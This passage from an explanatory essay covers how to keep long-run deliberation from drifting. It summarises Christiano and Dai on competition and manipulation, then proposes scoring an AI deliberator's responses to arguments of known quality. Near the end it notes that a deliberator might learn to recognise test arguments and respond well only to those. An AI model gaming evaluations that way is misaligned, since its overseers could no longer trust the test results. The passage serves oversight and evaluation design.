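Christiano doesn't expect the separation to be complete, because persuasion is part of both activities. People need to hear good arguments from others, but anyone who supplies arguments can also choose them to serve their own interests. He suggests that people could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. Deliberating separately protects people from manipulation by others, but they also miss others' insights and may find it hard to trust each other when they meet again.

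He also finds the loss of competition "scary", because competition currently limits the damage from bad reasoning. A community that keeps making factual errors will normally lose ground to one that doesn't. But if its AI systems guarantee its share of resources however badly it reasons, the community could hold on to absurd conclusions indefinitely. He suggests keeping some safer kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be the best place to live.

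Dai's objection goes further, raising the possibility that human deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. On this account, the intellectual habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely because societies with those habits conquered others, or others adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich. Dai also thinks people express beliefs partly to signal loyalty or intelligence, so standards of reasoning can drift like fashions if nothing penalises bad ones. If AI systems take over the pursuit of status and wealth, it's unclear what would still motivate people to think hard.

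Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for widespread, permanent decline of this kind, and Dai agreed that direct evidence would be hard to get. They disagreed widely about how much was at stake. Dai thought that more than half of the future's potential value would probably be lost to failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition would prevent perhaps half of the first 10%.

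A shield against drift also needs to distinguish helpful arguments from manipulation. Dai once imagined an AI filter that would model what an uncompromised acquaintance would naturally say and flag anything unusual. Such a filter might catch an impostor, but it would also flag a friend with a new idea. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against AI persuasion may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the question of how people should reason about philosophical problems. Until someone solves it, a stronger shield will probably also keep out more good arguments.

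### Testing with good and bad arguments

Outsiders could check on a deliberation by giving the reasoner arguments whose quality they already know. The Martingale Score doesn't require that knowledge, but a reasoner that never changes its views gets a perfect score. Testing with arguments of known quality would expose such a reasoner, because some of them should change its views.

Suppose an AI deliberator thinks there is a 40% chance that shrimp feel pain, and says that its concern for them depends on this. Testers show it a laboratory result that it agrees is four times as likely if shrimp feel pain as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, its odds should rise from 2 to 3 to 8 to 3, which is a probability of 73%. If it goes up only to 50%, its odds have been multiplied by 1.5 instead of 4. The testers can score this as

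response = log(1.5) / log(4) = 0.29

A score of 1 means the reasoner moved by the right amount, 0 means it didn't move, and above 1 means it overreacted. The testers would then check whether its concern for shrimp had also risen. If it hadn't, the reasoner might be like the thrifty man who accepted every step of the argument for a new heater but still refused to buy one.

Testers would also need worthless arguments, which they could make by changing one step in a good argument so that it no longer supports the conclusion, while keeping its length and style. Any movement towards that conclusion is a sign that bad arguments can persuade the deliberator. Finally, testers would compare its responses to arguments for and against its current view.

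| Deliberator | Response to good arguments | Movement after worthless arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | About 1 | About none |
| Ossified | About 0 | About none |
| Entrenched | About 1 when they favour its view, much less when they don't | Mostly towards its own view |
| Drifting with rhetoric | About 0 | Large |
| Persuadable by anything | About 1 or more | Large |

A single response will be noisy, so the testers should average many. If individual scores typically vary by 0.5, the average of a hundred independent ones is accurate to about 0.05. The testers should use temporary copies so that any invented evidence doesn't mislead the main deliberation. If the copies are conscious, though, deceiving and then deleting them would raise moral problems.

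Arguments about ultimate values are harder to grade than evidence about shrimp. Dai describes philosophical debate as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth layer of replies has 59,049. People who have read the same part of the tree still disagree about the conclusion, so testers can often tell that a step is invalid but can seldom tell how much a sound argument should change anyone's mind.

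The testers could partly avoid this by asking the deliberator at the start to write down what would change its mind about each important value, and by how much. Centuries later, they could test directly for ossification by presenting those reasons to a copy and checking whether it changes its mind as predicted. A copy might fail for a good reason, like the person who learned to distrust disgust, so the testers should ask it to explain why before they draw any conclusion.

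The test could cause drift if developers retrained the deliberator whenever it got a low score. Rewarding it for changing its mind might make it easier to persuade in general, and it might learn to recognise test arguments and respond well only to those. Keeping the arguments secret and replacing them regularly would help with the second problem. After a low score, the developers could also leave the deliberator unchanged and have people outside the deliberation review its recent conclusions before anyone acts on them.
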